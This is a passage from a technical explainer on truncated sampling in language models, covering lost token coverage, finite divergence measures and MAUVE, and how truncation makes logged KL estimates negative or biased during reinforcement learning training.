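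Keeping only one token also makes it harder to escape a loop. Hewitt and colleagues took the openings of 101 Wikipedia biographies and repeated the last three tokens of each five more times. GPT-2 Large continued the repetition in 47% of texts under nucleus sampling, 26% under eta sampling and 23% under epsilon sampling. They warn that truncation may stop models from discussing names and topics that are already rare.

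### How often people use the removed tokens

Garcés Arias and colleagues measured the loss on 5,261 human-written texts from fiction, Wikipedia and news. At each position, they checked whether the sampler would have kept the token that the writer actually used. These are averages over five open models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters:

| Rule | Average tokens kept | Lost mass | Human tokens excluded |
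|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | 10 | 18% | 18.8% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 50 | 8% | 8.1% |
| Top-p, threshold 0.9 | 86 | 8% | 8.8% |
| Top-p, threshold 0.95 | 211 | 4% | 4.7% |
| Epsilon sampling, floor 0.0003 | 91 | 4% | 4.2% |
| Locally typical, target mass 0.2 | 8 | 54% | 54.9% |

Even at a threshold of 0.95, nucleus sampling gives zero probability to about one in 21 human-written tokens. Epsilon sampling excludes slightly fewer, while keeping less than half as many candidate tokens on average, because it can keep a word such as "Glover" even when another word is very likely.

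The excluded tokens are often important to the meaning. In a separate analysis of three GPT-2 models with k = 50, the sampler excluded 24.4% of tokens in content words but only 2.7% of tokens in function words such as "the" and "of".

The match between the last two columns is also relevant to the desmoothing view. If the tail came mostly from smoothing, people would use its tokens less often than the model predicts. For example, if smoothing made up 2% of the model's probability, nearly all of it in the tail, a lost mass of 8% would correspond to about 6% of human tokens. The actual figure for nucleus sampling at 0.9 is 8.8%, so these models do not seem to give the tail too much probability overall.

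This match doesn't refute the desmoothing view, though. A model could give the tail the right total probability but assign it to the wrong words within the tail, and Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that the match doesn't prove the models are well calibrated. The test texts may also contain more unusual words than the models' training data. A smoothing share of 0.1% would be too small to see in these averages but would still add about one random word per 1,000 tokens.

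When truncation excludes a writer's exact word, the sampler's alternative may be just as good, since there is rarely only one good word. But the effect on vocabulary can be large. According to *GRAFT* (2026), changing only the decoding rule took one GPT-2 model from producing almost no rare words to producing 1.27 times as many as human text contains. The 1.27 ratio suggests that loose decoding can also overproduce rare words.

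### Training on truncated text

Lost coverage can last longer when truncated text is used to train another model. The removed tokens never appear in that text, so training on it does not directly reward the new model for giving them probability. If developers then truncate the new model's output and train on it again, coverage can shrink further.

Suppose a thousand tokens are equally likely and each new model copies its training distribution perfectly. Top-k with k = 40 removes 960 tokens in the first round and none after that. Nucleus sampling at 0.95 keeps 950 tokens in the first round, 903 in the second and 603 in the tenth. It stops removing tokens when 19 remain, because each then has a probability above 5%. Real models generalize from their training text rather than copying it, so they might still give some probability to tokens missing from that text.

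*Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) repeatedly trained models on their own output using several decoding methods, including top-k at 50 and nucleus sampling at 0.95. Models declined fastest with the deterministic methods, greedy decoding and beam search, and more steadily with the random ones. But sampling at a temperature of 0.9 produced the most repetitive text by the end, with diversity down 70%. Temperature sampling removes no tokens, so truncation cannot be the only cause of lost diversity.

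Even untruncated sampling loses some rare content when the training set is finite. A token with a probability of one in a million is missing from about 90% of samples of 100,000 draws. A larger sample would eventually include it, but a token that truncation always removes will never appear, however much text is sampled.

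## Which finite numbers measure how much coverage was lost?

Readers often prefer truncated text. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, asked crowd workers to compare passages from GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. On a scale fitted to the workers' choices, nucleus sampling scored 15.7 and untruncated sampling 9.0. Yet the KL divergence from human text to the nucleus sampler and the sampler's perplexity on that text are both infinite, the worst possible score on these standard measures. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, call this "perhaps too harsh a penalty" for an otherwise good generator.

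*Sparse Text Generation* (Martins, Marinho and Martins, 2020) describes the usual workaround, which was to generate text with truncation but report the perplexity of the full distribution. That perplexity is the same for every k and every nucleus threshold, so it can't be used to compare them.

Several other measures stay finite. In the five-token example with k = 3, truncation keeps a probability mass of Z = 0.90 and removes tokens D and E, which hold the other 0.10. The finite values range from 0.036 nats to more than 1 nat, depending on how each measure counts the removed tokens.

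### Measures that are finite by definition

The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. Truncation takes 1 − Z away from the removed tokens and adds the same amount to the kept ones, so

TV(p, q) = ½ [(1 − Z) + (1 − Z)] = 1 − Z

This is simply the lost mass, 0.10. It is also the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Here that event is drawing D or E, which has probability 0.10 under the base model and zero under the sampler. (Some papers, including van Erven and Harremoës, leave out the half and would report 0.20.)

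Rényi divergences of order a below 1 are finite too. The removed tokens drop out of the sum, because q(v) now has a positive exponent, 1 − a, and q(v) is zero. That leaves

D_a(p‖q) = 1/(a − 1) · log Σ_{v in S} p(v)^a [p(v)/Z]^(1−a) = a/(1 − a) · (−log Z)

At a = 1/2 the factor in front is 1, so the base-to-sampler divergence is 0.105 nats, the same as the sampler-to-base KL. The two match because Rényi divergence is symmetric at order 1/2, the only order with this property (Van Erven and Harremoës), and every order gives −log Z in the sampler-to-base direction. The base-to-sampler value rises to 0.95 nats at a = 0.9 and 10.4 at a = 0.99, and it grows without bound as a approaches 1, where it becomes the infinite KL.

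The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their midpoint, m = (p + q)/2. The midpoint gives D and E half their base probability, so neither comparison divides by zero:

KL(q‖m) = log [2/(1 + Z)] = 0.051 nats

KL(p‖m) = Z log [2Z/(1 + Z)] + (1 − Z) log 2 = 0.021 nats

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of the two, 0.036 nats. Martins and colleagues interpret it by supposing that a fair coin toss decides which distribution the next token comes from. The divergence is then the average information that the token gives about the toss. It cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, which is the information in one fair coin toss.

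### Putting some probability back

Another way to make the KL finite is to change the sampler. Suppose a program draws from the base model a small share e of the time and from the truncated sampler otherwise. A removed token then has probability e · p(v), so its log-ratio is log (1/e), whichever token it is. The base model draws removed tokens with probability 1 − Z, and they therefore contribute (1 − Z) log (1/e) to the divergence:

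KL(p‖mixture) = (1 − Z) log (1/e) − Z log [(1 − e)/Z + e]

The second term comes from the kept tokens and hardly changes once e is small. With k = 3, it settles at about −0.095 nats, while the first term grows by 0.23 nats each time e shrinks by a factor of ten. The total rises from 0.37 nats at e = 0.01 to 1.29 nats at e = 0.000001.

| Measure | Z = 0.97 | Z = 0.90 | Z = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
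| Total variation | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Jensen–Shannon, nats | 0.011 | 0.036 | 0.216 |
| Rényi, order 1/2, nats | 0.030 | 0.105 | 0.693 |
| Rényi, order 0.9, nats | 0.27 | 0.95 | 6.24 |
| KL with e = 0.01, nats | 0.11 | 0.37 | 1.96 |
| KL with e = one in a million, nats | 0.38 | 1.29 | 6.56 |

Every row ranks the three samplers the same way. The values in the last three rows mean little unless the order of the divergence or the mixing share is reported with them.

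### Epsilon-perplexity

Martins and colleagues smooth the sampler in a slightly different way. They add a constant ε to the probability of every token in the vocabulary, rescale, and compute perplexity as usual:

smoothed probability = (q(v) + ε) / (1 + εV)

where V is the vocabulary size. All removed tokens now get the same probability, however likely they were under the base model. With ε at one in a million, the smoothed KL for the five-token example is 1.00 nats, less than the 1.29 from mixing in the base model, because E's log-ratio is only log (0.03/ε).

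GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so adding even an ε of one in a million to each one's probability moves nearly 5% of the total. Martins and colleagues avoid an arbitrary choice by using whichever ε gives the lowest perplexity on the reference text. They acknowledge that the result describes a modified sampler rather than the real one.

They applied the measure to a GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters, after training it further on Wikipedia articles. They also computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the sampler's distribution and the word that the human author wrote, treated as a distribution with all its probability on that word. Lower is supposed to be better in both columns:

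| Sampler | Epsilon-perplexity | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 13.3 | 0.375 |
| Top-p, threshold 0.95 | 15.5 | 0.370 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 21.9 | 0.364 |
| Greedy | 512.5 | 0.355 |

The two columns rank the samplers in opposite orders. Epsilon-perplexity rises as the sampler excludes more of the words people use, so it tracks lost coverage. Greedy decoding has the best Jensen–Shannon score of the four, although human judges in the same paper gave greedy stories the lowest ratings for fluency, coherence and engagement.

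The trouble seems to come from comparing a distribution with a single token. Total variation is the simplest example, since its distance to the written token is one minus the probability the sampler gave that token. Suppose people wrote tokens A to E exactly as often as the base model predicts. The average distance would be 0.66 without truncation, 0.63 with k = 3 and 0.50 with greedy decoding. Greedy decoding gets the lowest distance even though it gives no probability to half the tokens people write, because putting all the probability on the most likely token raises the average probability of the written one. The Jensen–Shannon score can favour greedy decoding in the same way when the tail is long. If one token has probability 0.5 and thousands of others share the rest, the score averages about 0.45 without truncation and 0.35 with greedy decoding.

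This may also explain a result that Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) could not explain in *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters*. As truncation became stricter, total variation from the full distribution of a larger model, GPT-J, rose, while total variation from human text generally fell.

### MAUVE

MAUVE, the automatic score that Gareev and colleagues used to compare local and global normalization, uses all mixing shares, so there is no need to choose one. Pillutla and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. A generator makes a Type I error when it writes text that people would be unlikely to write, such as a repetitive loop, and a Type II error when it cannot write text that people plausibly would. If P is the distribution of human text and Q is the generator's, KL(Q‖P) measures the first error and KL(P‖Q) measures the second.

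KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) can each be infinite, so MAUVE compares P and Q with a mixture of the two, R_λ = λP + (1 − λ)Q. Each λ between 0 and 1 gives two finite numbers, KL(Q‖R_λ) and KL(P‖R_λ). As λ rises, the first grows and the second shrinks, and the pairs trace a curve called the divergence frontier. MAUVE converts each divergence d to exp(−5d), which lies between 0 and 1, and reports the area under the resulting curve. An area of 1 means that P and Q are identical.

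If the base model replaces human text, KL(P‖R_λ) is the earlier smoothed KL with e = λ. At λ = 1/2, the two KL divergences average to the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For the five-token example with k = 3, the area is 0.915.

Pillutla and colleagues approximate MAUVE for whole texts because nobody knows the probability of each possible human text. They take 5,000 human texts and 5,000 generated ones, and use a language model to turn each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. They then group the embeddings into 500 clusters and compute MAUVE from the share of each collection that falls in each cluster.

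For GPT-2 XL, the MAUVE score was 0.02 with greedy decoding, 0.88 with untruncated sampling and 0.94 with nucleus sampling. Epsilon-perplexity, where lower is better, was 11.4 for untruncated sampling and 13.7 for nucleus sampling, which is the opposite of how crowd workers ranked them. Across eight combinations of model size and sampler, MAUVE had a rank correlation of 0.95 with human ratings of how human-like the text was, while the best of the other automatic scores reached 0.83. This result made MAUVE popular, although it covers only eight systems.

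A sampler can get a higher MAUVE score by writing less bad text, even if it doesn't keep more coverage, so the separate curves are more informative. For a small news-writing model, Pillutla and colleagues found that nucleus sampling had a slightly lower Type I error and a higher Type II error than untruncated sampling.

### What MAUVE responds to

Clustering removes most of the causes of an infinite KL before the distributions are mixed. If a person writes a passage containing a word that truncation would have cut, and the generator writes a similar passage without it, both can fall in the same cluster and count as a match. Pimentel and colleagues show that the KL between clusters is never larger than the KL between the texts themselves, because clustering ignores differences within a cluster.

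They also found that the cluster-based approximation is poor in practice. Its probabilities for generated texts correlated negatively with the generator's actual probabilities for them. Yet every divergence they tried agreed better with human judgement when computed from clusters, and the ordinary KL from generator to human text did slightly better than MAUVE's area. They concluded that MAUVE works well because of the clusters, not the divergence frontier.

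To see what the clusters capture, they altered human texts and compared them with the originals. Shuffling the word order had a large effect, but deleting every "a", "an" and "the" had almost none. The texts without articles still scored closer to human writing than GPT-2 XL's output did. This is a serious weakness in a measure of lost coverage, because a generator that could never write "the" would have lost a great deal of coverage.

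Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2022) replied in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* that the clustering is not essential either. Estimating the divergences from nearest neighbours or a trained classifier worked nearly as well, whereas versions without a suitable embedding failed to show known differences between generators. Replacing KL with several other divergences did not change how the generators ranked. The two groups disagree about the clusters, but both groups' experiments suggest that the choice of divergence matters little. MAUVE seems to measure how similar two collections of text are in overall content and coherence more than it measures support.

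That makes MAUVE an awkward standard for judging other measures, but Meister and colleagues used it that way. They computed several divergences token by token for three models under many sampling settings, and checked which ones predicted the MAUVE score. With GPT-J as the reference, the KL from the sampler to GPT-J predicted it best, with rank correlations between −0.73 and −0.80 (negative because a lower divergence went with a higher score). The epsilon-smoothed KL from GPT-J to the sampler had correlations of only −0.33 to −0.49. They suggest using the KL from the sampler to GPT-J to choose sampling settings with little computation. But with human text as the reference, the order reversed for all three models, and the smoothed KL from human text to the sampler did better, at −0.42 to −0.61. No humans judged the texts, so the study doesn't settle which direction predicts quality.

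### One number per token, several per text

At a single position, total variation, the Rényi divergences, Jensen–Shannon and the KL to the mixture all depend on Z alone, once the order or the mixing share is fixed. So does the sampler-to-base KL. A lost mass of 0.10 and a divergence of 0.105 nats are the same fact in different units, and replacing the infinity with a finite number adds nothing that −log Z did not already contain. (Adding ε to every token is a partial exception, since the result also depends on how the lost mass is divided among the removed tokens.)

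Over a whole text, Z changes with the tokens already written, and each measure averages it differently. Let W be the product of the retained masses, Z_1 · Z_2 · … · Z_T, for a text drawn from the truncated sampler, and assume that these texts always end. Then

total variation = 1 − E[W]

Rényi divergence of order 1/2 = −2 log E[√W]

sampler-to-base KL = E[−log W]

The first line holds because the sampler gives every surviving text at least its base probability, so only the texts that truncation removes lose probability. E[W] is the probability that a text from the base model survives truncation.

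In the earlier case, where half of the sampler's texts are short and half are long, the sampler-to-base KL is 7.8 nats and 37% of the base model's texts survive. Total variation is therefore 0.63, and the Rényi divergence is 1.7 nats. If W were constant, a KL of 7.8 nats would mean that about one base-model text in 2,400 survives. The KL would keep rising if the long texts grew longer, but total variation would barely change because nearly all of the long texts are already lost.

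At ordinary text lengths, total variation barely distinguishes mild truncation from severe truncation, while the KL still separates them. For texts of exactly 1,000 tokens with Z = 0.99 throughout, total variation is already 0.99996, and a much harsher sampler could only raise it to 1.

Smoothing can mix the base model with the truncated sampler at every token or once per text. With Z = 0.97, 500 tokens and e = 0.01, mixing at every token gives a KL of about 54 nats from the base model to the smoothed sampler. If the program instead makes one random choice at the start, writing the whole text from the base model with probability 0.01 and from the truncated sampler otherwise, the KL cannot exceed log 100, or about 4.6 nats, because every text keeps at least 1% of its base probability.

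### Particular rare outputs

An average over all outputs gives little information about any one of them. If the total variation is 0.10, no event's probability has changed by more than 0.10, but an event with a probability of 0.05 could have dropped to zero. The sampler-to-base KL for one token limits the factor by which truncation can raise an event's probability, but there is no limit on the factor by which truncation can lower it.

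Suppose the base model answers a prompt with a particular 20-token sequence once in a million attempts, and the kept mass Z is 0.97 at every position. The truncated sampler writes that sequence 1.84 times as often as the base model if every token is in the kept set, and never if any token is outside it. Lost mass, Rényi divergence and KL can be the same in both cases. A developer who cares about the sequence can run the model over it once and check whether each token is in the kept set.

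## Why can a logged KL under truncated sampling come out negative?

KL divergence is never negative, but programs that train language models by reinforcement learning sometimes report negative values for it. They estimate the divergence from sampled tokens, and the estimate is valid only if the logged probabilities come from the same distribution as the tokens. Truncation breaks that condition when a program samples from the truncated distribution but logs probabilities under the full one.

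### Estimating KL from sampled tokens

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is the policy, π, and developers measure its drift from a fixed model called the reference, ρ. The KL from policy to reference is the average of log [π(v)/ρ(v)] over tokens that the policy draws. Computing it exactly requires both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position, which uses a lot of memory. Most trainers therefore use only the token drawn at each position and average log π(v) − log ρ(v) over those tokens. Researchers call this the k1 estimator.

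Take a vocabulary of three tokens:

| Token | Policy | Reference | Log-ratio | Policy after top-k, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.182 | 0.625 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.154 | 0.375 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.386 | 0 |

Without truncation, the log-ratios average 0.5 × −0.182 + 0.3 × −0.154 + 0.2 × 1.386 = 0.140 nats, which is the true KL. Four draws in five have a negative log-ratio, but the large positive value for C outweighs them on average. The average over a short log can still be negative by chance. This happens 38% of the time with ten tokens and almost never with 1,000.

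### The missing −log Z

Top-k sampling with k = 2 removes C and divides the other two probabilities by the policy's retained mass, Z = 0.8. If the trainer still logs the full policy's probabilities, the average is

0.625 × −0.182 + 0.375 × −0.154 = −0.172 nats

More samples don't help, because C never appears to balance A and B.

To find the error, write π_S for the truncated policy, which equals π/Z on the kept set S. Its KL to the reference is

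KL(π_S‖ρ) = Σ_{v in S} π_S(v) log [π(v) / (Z ρ(v))] = logged average − log Z

Here the corrected value is −0.172 + 0.223 = 0.051 nats. The logged average is always too low by −log Z, even when it is positive. For whole texts, the missing amount is the sum of −log Z over the positions in each text, averaged over the sampled texts.

No such correction recovers the full policy's KL of 0.140, because the log-ratios of removed tokens are never logged. Computing the exact KL over the whole vocabulary at each sampled position would give 0.140 here. But the preceding text would still come from the truncated policy, so the total for a whole text would not be the full policy's KL.

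The projection identity shows when the logged average can be negative. Let ρ(S) be the total probability that the reference gives to the kept set. No distribution on S can have a KL to the reference below −log ρ(S), so

logged average ≥ log [Z / ρ(S)]

A negative average therefore requires the policy to give the kept tokens less total probability than the reference does. In the example, these totals are 0.80 and 0.95, so the average can't be lower than −0.172, which is very close to the logged value. The policy and the reference have nearly the same odds of A against B, so nearly all of the logged value comes from the difference in total probability.

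Since ρ(S) is at most 1, the average also cannot fall below log Z. For nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95, the average is therefore at least −0.051 nats per token, apart from sampling noise. If the logged average is much lower at that setting, something else is wrong too. Top-k sampling has no comparably tight lower limit.

### A trained policy that is truncated later

A developer might train with pure sampling, log the KL correctly, and truncate only when users run the model. In the example, the logged KL would be 0.140 nats, while the model that users see would have a KL of 0.051 nats from the reference. Truncation brings the policy closer to the reference here because training mainly raised the probability of C, from 0.05 to 0.20, and top-k then removes C.

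Truncation can also move a policy further away. A policy that still equals the reference has a KL of zero, and truncating it raises this to −log Z. By the projection identity,

KL(π_S‖ρ) = KL(π_S‖ρ_S) − log ρ(S)

where ρ_S is the reference truncated to the same kept set. The first term measures how training changed the odds among the surviving tokens, which is only 0.0001 nats in the example. The second depends on how much probability the reference gave to those tokens, and it is 0.051. A reported KL for a trained model therefore needs to come with the sampling settings to which it applies.

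### How a policy can earn reward from the error

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually subtracts the KL estimate from the reward:

total reward = score − β × KL

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the estimate is negative, the penalty becomes a bonus. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, part of the documentation for its open-source training library TRL, warns that a policy can learn to drive the estimate down, and that this may be much easier than learning to earn the actual reward.

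Suppose the policy in the example becomes almost flat, with C just below A and B so that top-k still removes it. The truncated policy's true KL rises from 0.051 to 0.087 nats, and the full policy's rises from 0.140 to 0.420. But the logged average falls from −0.172 to −0.318 nats, so the term that should discourage drift gives the policy a larger bonus for it.

The FAQ lists a minimum text length as another cause. A program enforces the minimum by removing the end-of-text token until the text is long enough, which is truncation that keeps every other token. Suppose the policy gives the end token a probability of 0.99, the reference gives it 0.01, and both give the other tokens the same relative probabilities. The logged average is then log (0.01/0.99), or −4.6 nats per token, while the truncated policy's true KL is 0.01. With β = 0.05 and a minimum of 53 tokens, the negative logged KL would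 add about 12 points of reward, although the policy writes exactly what the reference would write under the same minimum length.

Hugging Face describes this second case the other way round, with a policy that gives the end token a very low probability and the other tokens high ones. By the formula above, that policy would not produce a negative average, because its retained mass would be close to 1. The bonus comes from putting probability on a token that the sampler cannot draw.

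For training, the FAQ recommends pure sampling, with top-k set to 0 (off), top-p set to 1.0, and minimum length set to −1 so that the end token is available from the start. It suggests returning to these settings if the KL is negative under others.

The FAQ's text dates from 2024 or earlier, but its advice still matches the library. The index of Hugging Face's *TRL* documentation listed a training FAQ in June 2026. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the library's trainer for GRPO sets top-k to 0 and top-p to 1.0 by default. The KL coefficient β also defaults to zero, and the documentation cites studies that found the KL term was not essential for GRPO. With β at zero, the trainer doesn't log the KL, so the problem arises only for developers who turn on the penalty and also change the sampling settings. According to Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the trainer for PPO, an older algorithm,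 still applies a KL penalty by default, with a coefficient of 0.05.

A negative KL can have other causes. In a forum post titled *Unstable PPO training*, a user quotes a TRL warning that the KL had reached −5,529.82. According to the warning, this might precede a failed run and is sometimes caused by wrong generation settings. The same log showed an average probability ratio of about 2 × 10^15, while Hugging Face says the ratio between the current and old policies should stay near 1. Truncation alone would not explain a ratio that large. One fix the user tried, setting a minimum length, could have made the KL estimate worse.

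### An estimator that hides the problem

The GRPO trainer estimates the KL with a formula that John Schulman proposed in 2020, known as k3. With r = ρ(v)/π(v), the estimate for one token is

r − 1 − log r

This is never negative, because log r is at most r − 1. It adds r − 1 to the k1 value, and under pure sampling the addition averages zero:

Σ_v π(v) · ρ(v)/π(v) − 1 = Σ_v ρ(v) − 1 = 0

So k3 has the same average as k1 and usually less noise. In the example without truncation, both average 0.140, but the per-token standard deviation is 0.25 for k3 and 0.62 for k1. The PPO documentation offers both, describes both as unbiased, and repeats Schulman's remark that k3 "appears to be a strictly better estimator".

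Under truncation, r averages ρ(S)/Z instead of 1. In the example, this average is 0.95/0.80 = 1.19, so k3 gives −0.172 + 0.188 = 0.016 nats. This is neither the truncated policy's KL (0.051) nor the full policy's (0.140), but it looks like a plausible small divergence, whereas k1's −0.172 is clearly wrong because it is negative. A positive k3 value is no evidence that the sampler and the logged probabilities match.

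Logging the truncated policy's own probabilities fixes k1 but not k3. The average of r is then ρ(S), so the average of k3 is the true KL minus the probability that the reference gives to the removed tokens. In the example this is 0.051 − 0.050, or about 0.001 nats. The proof that k3 is unbiased assumes that the sampler can draw every token the reference can, which is not true of a truncated policy.

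k3 misses a larger fraction of the KL when truncation is milder. If the policy still equals the reference and Z = 0.90, the truncated policy's KL is 0.105 nats and k3 gives 0.005. If Z = 0.99, the KL is 0.010 and k3 gives 0.00005.

### Log-probabilities before and after truncation

A program can record a token's log-probability before or after truncation. For A in the example, these are log 0.5 = −0.693 and log 0.625 = −0.470, which differ by −log Z. The same choice exists for the reference, and the logged value depends on both. These are the averages over tokens from the truncated policy, when top-k with k = 2 applies to each model separately:

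| Policy's log-probabilities | Reference's log-probabilities | k1 average | k3 average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before truncation | Before truncation | −0.172 | 0.016 |
| After truncation | Before truncation | 0.051 | 0.001 |
| After truncation | After truncation | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Before truncation | After truncation | −0.223 | 0.027 |

Only the middle two values in the k1 column are KL divergences between distributions a developer might care about. The divergence is 0.051 between the sampler and the full reference, and 0.0001 between the sampler and a reference that is also truncated.

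By default, vLLM, a widely used open-source engine for fast text generation, returns log-probabilities from the model's raw output, before temperature, penalties or truncation. To get the values after all of these steps, a developer has to change a setting from "raw_logprobs" to "processed_logprobs".

The default has changed. According to a comment in vLLM's sampler code, the engine's previous version computed log-probabilities after applying penalties and temperature. The same request could therefore return different log-probabilities after an upgrade, even with the same model and sampled tokens. Training libraries may also override the engine's default. For verl, another open-source library for reinforcement learning, the configuration guide *训练配置参数与指标说明* gives "processed_logprobs" as the setting for rollouts.

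Even the processed log-probabilities do not always describe the distribution that produced the token. When every request in a batch uses greedy decoding, vLLM's code picks the most probable token and skips the temperature and truncation steps. The processed log-probability for A would then be −0.693, although the correct value is zero because greedy decoding always chooses A. Top-k with k = 1 also always chooses A, but it goes through the truncation step, so its processed log-probability should be zero.

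Temperature creates the same kind of mismatch. If a program samples from the full policy at a temperature of 0.7 but logs probabilities at a temperature of 1, the k1 average in the example is 0.067 nats, while the true KL from the sampled distribution to the reference is 0.079. This error is easier to miss because the result stays positive. The PPO trainer samples at 0.7 by default, so anyone who adapts its code has to apply the same temperature to the logged probabilities.

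Many trainers do not use the engine's log-probabilities for the KL at all and compute the policy's probabilities again in a separate pass over the finished text. That pass uses the full softmax unless someone has programmed it to repeat the truncation, so it gives values from before truncation regardless of the engine's setting. (The same mismatch can also bias the learning updates themselves.)

### Which directions stay finite

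Truncating the reference has a different effect from truncating the policy. The table gives both directions of KL for each combination of full and truncated distributions, with values from the three-token example where available. The entries hold when both full distributions give every token a positive probability and truncation removes at least one token.

| What is truncated | KL from policy to reference | KL from reference to policy |
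|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.140 | 0.094 |
| Policy only | 0.051 | infinite |
| Reference only | infinite | 0.223 |
| Both, with the same kept set | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Both, and the reference keeps all of the policy's tokens plus others | finite | infinite |
| Both, and the policy keeps all of the reference's tokens plus others | infinite | finite |
| Both, and each keeps a token that the other removes | infinite | infinite |

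A KL is finite here exactly when the distribution supplying the average cannot produce a token that the other one has removed.

Two models with the same sampling settings can still keep different sets of tokens. Under top-k, both models keep k tokens, so if the sets differ, each contains a token the other lacks, and the KL is infinite in both directions. Under nucleus sampling, the sets can also differ in size. With a threshold of 0.90, the reference in the example keeps only A and B, which hold 0.95 of its probability. The policy also keeps C, because A and B hold only 0.80 of its probability. The KL from policy to reference is then infinite, and one policy draw in five has an infinite log-ratio.

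When such tokens are rare, the infinity may not appear in the log for a long time. A developer who only wants to penalize drift from the reference can avoid the infinity by leaving the reference untruncated, as in the table's second row.

### Summing KL over only the top k tokens

Some recent methods use "top-k" to mean calculating KL with less compute by summing over only the top k tokens instead of the whole vocabulary. They do not truncate the sampler, so the policy can still draw any token. The −log Z correction does not apply to these methods, but they have other errors.

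Leaving out the terms for less likely tokens can also produce a negative number. Summing only the A and B terms of the full policy's KL gives 0.5 × −0.182 + 0.3 × −0.154 = −0.137 nats. The omitted term for C is 0.277, which would make the total positive. This is a severe example, since the top two tokens hold only 80% of the policy's probability.

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient KL Divergence Estimation via Truncated Top-K Integration for Large Language Models*, save memory by estimating KL from a sum over only the top k tokens at each position, relying on those tokens to hold most of the probability. Their method, TIKE, also weights the results to correct for the difference between the policy that generated the rollouts and the policy being updated. They report that TIKE closely tracked the exact sum over the vocabulary, with almost no variance, and that models trained with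 it did better than those trained with estimates based on the sampled token alone.

A second approach rescales both distributions over the top tokens before comparing them. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train "lenses", small add-ons that turn a model's internal activations into next-token predictions. Training minimizes the KL from the model's final prediction to the lens's prediction. On GPT-2 Small, restricting the KL sum to the model's 256 most probable tokens cut peak memory from 16.3 to 4.7 gigabytes and made training 1.59 times as fast, but raised the KL at the final layer from 0.043 to 0.054.

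Rescaling guarantees a result of zero or more, but it ignores differences in the total probability outside the top k. In the three-token example, it gives 0.0001 instead of 0.140 because it discards the large disagreement over C. Pettyjohn and colleagues therefore describe the restricted sum as a different objective, not a way to calculate the same one with less computation. The restricted sum worked poorly on early layers, so they also developed a version that computes the top tokens' contribution exactly and samples from the rest, which gives unbiased gradients for the full KL.

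A third approach pools the remaining tokens into one. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL*, use it to check how far a policy has moved from the one that generated the rollouts. They need an approximation because production inference engines expose log-probabilities for only the most probable tokens, typically 20 or fewer. Their sum covers those tokens, the sampled token if it is not already among them, and a single "tail" token with all the remaining probability.

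The pooled KL is never negative and never exceeds the true KL. In the example it is exact, at 0.140 nats, because C is the only token in the tail. If C were instead two tokens, each with probability 0.10 under the policy, and with probabilities 0.04 and 0.01 under the reference, the true KL would be 0.184 nats, but the pooled KL would still be 0.140. Zhou and colleagues expect the gap to be very small in practice, since the top tokens typically account for more than 99% of the probability.

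## What happens when reinforcement learning trains on truncated samples?

Reinforcement learning for language models alternates between an inference engine, which generates responses called rollouts, and a trainer, which adjusts the model's weights to make highly rewarded responses more probable. If the engine uses top-k or nucleus sampling, the rollouts come from the truncated distribution, but most trainers compute their probabilities with the full softmax. This mismatch can make a logged KL negative, and in training it also changes what the model learns.

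### Tokens that the sampler never draws

Let π be the policy and q the truncated sampler, which equals π/Z on the kept set S. The trainer gives each response an advantage A, usually its reward minus the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt. It then raises the log-probability of the response's tokens if A is positive and lowers it if A is negative. In the simplest case, where every position has its own logits, drawing token y changes them by

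Δz = ηA(e_y − π)

where η is the step size and e_y is 1 for the drawn token and 0 for all others. The drawn token's logit therefore rises by ηA(1 − π(y)), and every other token's logit falls by ηA times its probability.

If every response has an advantage of 1, the rewards contain no information, and under pure sampling the updates cancel on average. Token D in the five-token example has a probability of 0.07. Its logit rises by 0.93η in 7% of draws and falls by 0.07η in the other 93%, so the average change is zero. But a sampler with k = 3 never draws D, so D's logit falls by 0.07η on every draw.

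For a constant advantage c, the average change in the logits over the sampler's draws is ηc(q − π). With η = c = 1, the changes are +0.056 for A, +0.028 for B, +0.017 for C, −0.070 for D and −0.030 for E. This update raises the retained mass Z from 0.900 to 0.909. An advantage of −1 would instead lower Z to 0.891.

### A constant advantage follows the KL gradient

The same result holds for any network. With the sampler q held fixed, only the second term of KL(q‖π) = Σ q log q − Σ q log π depends on the weights, so

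∇KL(q‖π) = −Σ_v q(v) ∇log π(v)

Adding c to every advantage adds c Σ_v q(v) ∇log π(v) to the average update, which equals −c∇KL(q‖π). A positive c moves the policy toward the sampler, and a negative c moves it away. Because this KL equals −log Z, where Z is the retained mass, the extra update is also c∇log Z for a fixed kept set. In effect, it raises or lowers the retained mass, depending on the sign of c.

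Under pure sampling, q equals π and the gradient is zero, so developers can subtract any constant from the rewards without changing the average update. Many algorithms rely on this.

Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, split the average update at a position into two parts:

average update = (average reward) × (average of ∇log π under q) + covariance of reward and ∇log π

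They call the first part drift and the second signal. Only the signal depends on which tokens led to which rewards. The drift is equivalent to ordinary training on the sampler's output. This would be harmless if the sampler were fixed, because the policy would eventually match the sampler. But the engine loads the new weights after each update, so the sampler changes too, and the error can build up.

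### Importance ratios leave the drift in place

The standard correction for drawing from the wrong distribution is to weight each token by the importance ratio π(y)/q(y). For any function f, this gives

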